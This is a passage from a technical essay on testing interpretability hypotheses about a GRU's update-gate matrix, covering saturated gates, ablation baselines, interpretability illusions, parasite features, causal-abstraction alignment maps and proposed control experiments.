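If a hidden state consists of two numbers that are always equal, the weight rows (1, 1) and (2, 0) give the same output. For example, both turn the state (3, 3) into 6. Their outputs differ only on states such as (3, 1), which never occur. Similarly, a replacement for W_hz can differ from it in most entries and still produce identical gates on every list.

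Weight substitution therefore tests what a matrix does to the states that occur, and comparing the entries of the two matrices is uninformative. *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs* (2020) gives another reason not to compare entries. When a task is low-dimensional, training adds a low-rank matrix to the random initial recurrent weights, so the comparison could mostly reflect those random weights.

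A better test is to run the original network, collect its states, and multiply them by both matrices. The results should agree at every step, because the gate receives these products. Close agreement shows only that the matrices act similarly on the collected states. Longer lists or edits to the states can move them in directions where the two matrices differ.

### Errors that a saturated gate hides

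Agreement on the final output is a much weaker requirement than agreement on these products, because the sigmoid flattens large values. Suppose that the gate's pre-activation, its value before the sigmoid, is 8 in the trained network and 5 with the replacement. The share of a stored value that survives is then:

| Pre-activation | Gate z | After 6 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.998 | 0.97 |
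| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.960 | 0.51 |

On a six-digit list, the network with the replacement matrix loses 4% of the value. A decoder that only has to tell ten digits apart would probably still pick the right one, so accuracy could stay at 100% even though the pre-activation is off by more than a third. After 100 steps, the trained network would still have almost all of the value, while the network with the replacement matrix would have about half.

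The same error has a much larger effect near zero. If the pre-activation falls from 1 to -2, the gate drops from 0.73 to 0.12, so a dimension that kept most of its contents now loses most of them. For a network with nearly closed or fully open gates, a short list therefore tests little more than whether each pre-activation has the right sign and a reasonable size. The test is stricter for the small GRUs of Csordás and colleagues because their gates close gradually, and the intermediate values determine how strongly each token enters the state.

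Longer lists would expose the error only if the original network can handle them. A GRU trained on six digits may be unable to represent a seventh, and then both versions fail. The researcher can instead compare the pre-activations directly, which shows the difference between 8 and 5 after one step.

### When copying hardly needs the matrix

A GRU that copies by pushing the digits onto a stack doesn't need W_hz to find a free slot. W_hz could be almost any matrix, within limits, so a replacement would succeed with or without filler-role structure.

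One check is to set W_hz to zero. If accuracy stays high, the success of the replacement is not evidence that it captures what W_hz does. If accuracy collapses, the reason may be only that the gates have moved away from their usual level. A fairer check replaces the product of W_hz and the hidden state with its average over many lists and steps, which keeps each gate at a typical level but stops it from responding to the state. Yedetore and Kim mention neither check.

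A separate average for each position would not be a suitable baseline, because it should work if the hypothesis is true. If W_hz finds the next free position regardless of the digits, its output is the same for all lists of a given length, so replacing that output with the average for that length changes nothing.

Work on other networks shows why such baselines matter. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) tested trained networks by resetting one layer to its values from before training or giving it new random values, leaving the other layers as trained and doing no further training. It calls a layer "ambient" if accuracy barely falls and "critical" otherwise. A successful replacement in an ambient layer shows little about what the original layer computed.

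The comparison also depends on the choice of random matrix. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) reports that a network can fall to chance accuracy when a layer's weights are replaced with new random values, but stay above chance when they are reset to their values from before training. The paper suggests that the signs of the weights are an important reason. If training leaves many signs unchanged, the starting matrix shares more of them with the trained matrix than a fresh random matrix does. A replacement for W_hz might beat fresh random numbers merely because more of its signs match those of the trained matrix, so the researcher should also test the GRU's own starting matrix.

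### When the replacement fails

A failed replacement is also hard to interpret, because errors can build up over the five steps at which W_hz acts on a six-digit list. If each step went right 95% of the time, independently of the others, 77% of the lists would come out right. At 90% per step, 59% would. In practice the steps are not independent. If a gate opens the wrong slot at the second digit, it erases the first digit, and the later gates then respond to a state that the original network would never produce.

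To separate the initial error from its consequences, the researcher can feed the replacement the original network's state at every step and compare the two networks' gates. If the gates agree at every step but the modified network fails when it runs on its own states, small errors are accumulating, and the hypothesis may be close to correct. If the gates disagree from the start, the replacement is wrong.

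Even if the replacement fails, the network may still use fillers and roles. The researcher may have chosen the wrong role scheme, or the network may store its tokens in a form that the replacement can't handle. For example, an onion code marks position only by magnitude, so its roles are single numbers, and no linear operation can determine which positions are full. A replacement that requires linearly independent roles would fail on a GRU that uses this code, even though the GRU stores its tokens systematically.

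### Simplified models in unfamiliar conditions

A replacement may also match the network on familiar inputs but diverge from it on others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small Transformers that predicted closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. Hewitt and colleagues used the same kind of language for their recurrent stacks. An attention layer uses vectors called keys and queries to determine which earlier tokens to draw on. Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors in the second layer and checked whether the network's predictions changed.

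An SVD reduced the keys and queries to four dimensions without changing the network's predictions on new strings whose bracket patterns had occurred in training. On patterns that had not occurred in training, the original network was almost perfect, but the simplified one often gave different answers. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. A simplified version with eight dimensions did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

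A simplified network can also generalise better than the original. Friedman and colleagues replaced the network's spread-out attention with attention to a single token, as in an idealised algorithm. The simplified network matched the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. A researcher who had studied only the simplified network would have overestimated how well the original generalises.

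Similar gaps appeared in larger Transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplifying one attention head changed the network's correct predictions more often in programming languages it was not trained on. The effect was largest for words that had already appeared in the code. For one head, the simplified and original networks agreed on 75% of these words in Java and as few as 61% in another language. This head seems to copy earlier text, so simplification did the most damage to the kind of operation that list tasks require.

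One cause may be that dimensions with little variance can still matter. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that had learned an easy and a hard feature. With only the two strongest dimensions of its representation, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one.

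*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) examined networks trained by reinforcement learning to integrate information over time and choose actions. A low-rank part of the recurrent weights produced the main pattern of activity, but the networks needed higher-rank parts to localise precisely and to be robust to unfamiliar inputs. The copying operator S has a rank no higher than the number of positions, so a replacement based on S could reproduce the main behaviour of W_hz but omit small corrections that matter only on unusual lists.

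These findings apply almost directly to weight substitution, because Friedman and colleagues also changed one component and left the rest as trained. The main difference is that a GRU applies W_hz at every step to a state that W_hz has already helped to produce, whereas a Transformer applies its second attention layer once at each position. A longer list is therefore an unfamiliar input that also gives the GRU more steps in which an error can grow.

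The result with idealised attention also means that the replacement should not do better than the original. A clean version of S might copy long lists that the trained GRU gets wrong, which would make it a worse description of the GRU even though it copies better. The researcher should check whether the two networks make the same mistakes, not just whether their accuracies match.

### Pathways that an intervention creates

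An intervention can also succeed by opening a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this for swaps along a single direction of a hidden state. Their toy network has three hidden units with the values x, 0 and x, and it computes its output as

```
0 × (unit 1)  +  2 × (unit 2)  +  1 × (unit 3)  =  x
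```

The signal travels only through unit 3. Unit 1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0.

Now take a base input of 1, with the state (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5, with the state (5, 0, 5). Swapping the component along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2 adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state. The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping unit 3 would give the same output, but this swap left unit 3 unchanged. The output changed because the swap added half of the difference between the two states in unit 1 to unit 2.

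Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in a language model, in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. They don't reject such swaps altogether, because they found a direction in another part of the model that does seem to carry the information. They also connect the problem to weights, since a swap along one direction has nearly the same effect as adding a rank-1 matrix to the weights. Such an edit can change a fact that the model recalls by activating a dormant route, even if the edited matrix never stored the fact. This would explain an earlier finding that fact editing works in places where the fact does not seem to be stored.

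Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". A network's states normally vary in directions that a later matrix ignores, so even a valid direction will usually overlap with them. Makelov and colleagues had tested for an illusion by removing this overlap and checking whether the effect of the swap shrank. When Wu and colleagues applied this test to unit 3 of the toy network, the obviously genuine route, the output fell from 5 to 1.8, so the test wrongly classified that route as an illusion.

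That figure depends on whether the remaining part of the direction is rescaled to length 1. Makelov and colleagues do rescale it, which Wu and colleagues say would make the drop even larger. In this example, rescaling removes the drop, and the output is 5 again. But the rescaled swap also gives 5 for the suspicious direction between units 1 and 2. Without rescaling, that direction gives 2.6, which is better than the genuine direction's result. The objection therefore stands, because the test can't identify the genuine route in the toy network with or without rescaling.

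Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from the language model. In the layers where Makelov and colleagues found illusory directions, swaps produced the predicted answer at most 4.2% of the time, although the model normally solved 91.6% of the problems. Makelov and colleagues instead measured how far a swap shifted the model's relative scores for two names. Wu and colleagues take the low success rate to mean that the search found no relevant structure. This weakens the evidence that such illusions are common, but the toy network still shows that a swap can succeed completely without changing anything on the route that normally carries the signal.

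Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave a stronger demonstration in *Parasite Features*. They used a linear search to look in the language model Pythia-1b for a feature that makes the verb singular after "the man" and plural after "the woman", a rule no competent model of English should use. The search found a feature that controlled the verb in this way by connecting a direction that separates the two genders to an unrelated one that affects the verb. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map always exists if one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output.

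Their other example is a feature that researchers had thought plausible: in two-digit addition, a model might record whether to carry a 1 into the tens. A linear search in Llama 3.1 8B found two dimensions that let the researchers control the carrying. But removing these dimensions lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this isn't proof, but it suggests that the model doesn't need those dimensions to add.

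Not all of this applies to a GRU. A direction that W_hz ignores isn't disconnected, because the gate still carries it to the next step, where W_hn or the decoder may use it. A replacement derived only from fits to hidden states is also less able to exploit accidental routes than one trained to produce the right outputs. If Yedetore and Kim had tuned their replacement for accuracy, the warning would apply in full.

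A replacement can still work by a different method from the original. Suppose the state contains the digits in slots and, in other dimensions, the number of steps so far. The trained W_hz might use the step count to find the next slot, while the replacement uses the slots that are already full. After the digits 3, 7, 6, both open slot 4, so the substitution succeeds even though W_hz never computed S.

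Erasing a digit from the middle of the sequence would test whether the trained W_hz opens slots based on which ones are full or on the step count. If the GRU has stored 3, 7, 6, the researcher can erase the 7 from slot 2 before the GRU reads a 5. The hand-built matrix opens any empty slot that comes first or follows a full one, so it would open slots 2 and 4, and the decoder should output 3, 5, 6, 5. A matrix that uses the step count would open only slot 4. The researcher can run this test on the original network without replacing W_hz.

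### Alignment maps without limits

The search for routes becomes trivial if it may use any function. In research on causal abstraction, a network counts as implementing an algorithm if swapping values inside the network changes its output as the corresponding swap in the algorithm would. An alignment map translates the network's hidden states into the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, under a few assumptions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task if this map can be any reversible function.

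The theorem's most important assumption is that different inputs never produce the same hidden state. Each state then identifies its input, so the map can work like a lookup table that lists, for every state, the values the algorithm would have for that input. After a swap, the map gives a hidden state that leads to the required output, so the theorem also assumes that every layer has such a state for every output. Its other assumptions are that the possible inputs form a countable set and that the network has enough layers in the right order for the algorithm's steps.

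The paper's experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. The researchers used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". With a flexible map, swaps in untrained Pythia models gave the predicted name 100% of the time, but the map failed when the test sentences contained names it hadn't been trained on. The researchers conclude that a good map should work on new data, although they add that their flexible maps did generalise in the main experiments.

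Allowing only linear maps blocks the theorem, but linear maps can miss nonlinear codes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophical account, notes that researchers disagree about whether linear maps allow too much or too little. It cites the onion codes as plainly nonlinear, though to its authors' knowledge, nobody had yet found a nonlinear code for such a variable in a large pretrained language model. On this account, the dispute is partly about which operations on a network can count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. The parasite features show that linear maps can also allow too much, so controls are still needed.

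Weight substitution avoids the most serious part of this problem. A replacement for W_hz must work in the network's own coordinates, together with the other trained matrices. The theorem allows a different map for every layer, but a GRU uses the same W_hz at every step, so a single replacement must work at every position. The assumption that different inputs produce distinct hidden states can also fail in recurrent networks. In the parity network of van Rossem and Saxe, many strings lead to the same state, so no map can recover which string the network read.

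The problem would return if a researcher replaced W_hz with a flexible nonlinear function trained to produce the right gates, because the function could learn the gates for each list without relying on fillers and roles. The affine map in the decomposition allows a milder version of the problem. Researchers could guard against it by withholding some digit-position pairs from the fit and testing the replacement on lists that contain them.

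### A stronger test

A better experiment would begin by fitting fillers and roles to the hidden states and then freezing them. The researcher would derive the replacement from these vectors and set its scale by comparing pre-activations, not by maximising accuracy. The same network would then run with several other matrices in place of W_hz:

| Matrix in place of W_hz | What high accuracy would mean |
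|---|---|
| Zero, or a constant average output | The task hardly needs W_hz |
| W_hz from before training | Training changed little in W_hz that the task needs |
| Random directions, with the replacement's rank and scale | Rank and scale are enough |
| The closest matrix to W_hz of the same rank | A few directions are enough, with or without roles |
| The same roles in a shuffled order | The order of the roles doesn't matter |

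The matrices of equal rank are necessary because training can itself produce low-rank changes. A network that keeps only the six strongest directions of W_hz might copy well regardless of what those directions represent. If the filler-role replacement does about as well with far fewer fitted numbers, that supports the hypothesis, unless random directions also do as well.

The lists should also be longer than those used for the fit. For example, the researcher could train a GRU on lists of up to 20 digits and fit the decomposition only to those of up to ten. A recursive scheme determines the roles for positions 11 to 20, so the replacement needs no new fitting. The network with the replacement should match the original network's gate values and mistakes on the longer lists.

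In the poster's experiment, the encoder's five other weight matrices might have compensated for faults in the replacement. Replacing all six would rule this out. However, if the whole encoder comes from the theory, success shows only that the theory can produce final states that the decoder can use. The substitution test on hidden states shows much the same without any encoder. Joint replacement is therefore useful only alongside a comparison of the gates and candidates at each step with those of the original encoder. Replacing the matrices one at a time first would also be sensible, since a failure would otherwise be very hard to trace.

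The most demanding test would change the matrix so that the theory predicts a new behaviour. In the hand-built matrix, each slot opens when the slot before it is full. To make the network skip slot 2, the researcher keeps that slot closed and lets slot 3 open when slot 1 is full:

```
      normal copying               skipping slot 2

     [  Q   0   0   0 ]           [  Q   0   0   0 ]
2c × [ -Q   Q   0   0 ]      2c × [  0   0   0   0 ]
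     [  0  -Q   Q   0 ]           [ -Q   0   Q   0 ]
     [  0   0  -Q   Q ]           [  0   0  -Q   Q ]
```

The digits 3, 7, 6 should then end up in slots 1, 3 and 4. The theory doesn't predict what the decoder will output for the empty slot, which did not occur in training. Reordering the slots avoids this problem. If the matrix fills slots 1, 3, 2 and 4 in that order, the list 3, 7, 6, 2 should come out as 3, 6, 7, 2. A damaged network would be very unlikely to swap only the second and third digits of every list.

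Even this would show only that the altered matrix controls the network, because the altered matrix replaces W_hz. To test the trained matrix, the researcher can keep it and add the difference between the two hand-built matrices. If W_hz selects the next slot based on which slots are full, the digits 3, 7, 6 should again go to slots 1, 3 and 4. If it uses a step count, it will open slot 3 for the third digit as usual, and the 6 will overwrite the 7. In a trained GRU, the researcher would have to build the difference from the fitted roles, because the slots may not line up with the units as neatly as they do here.
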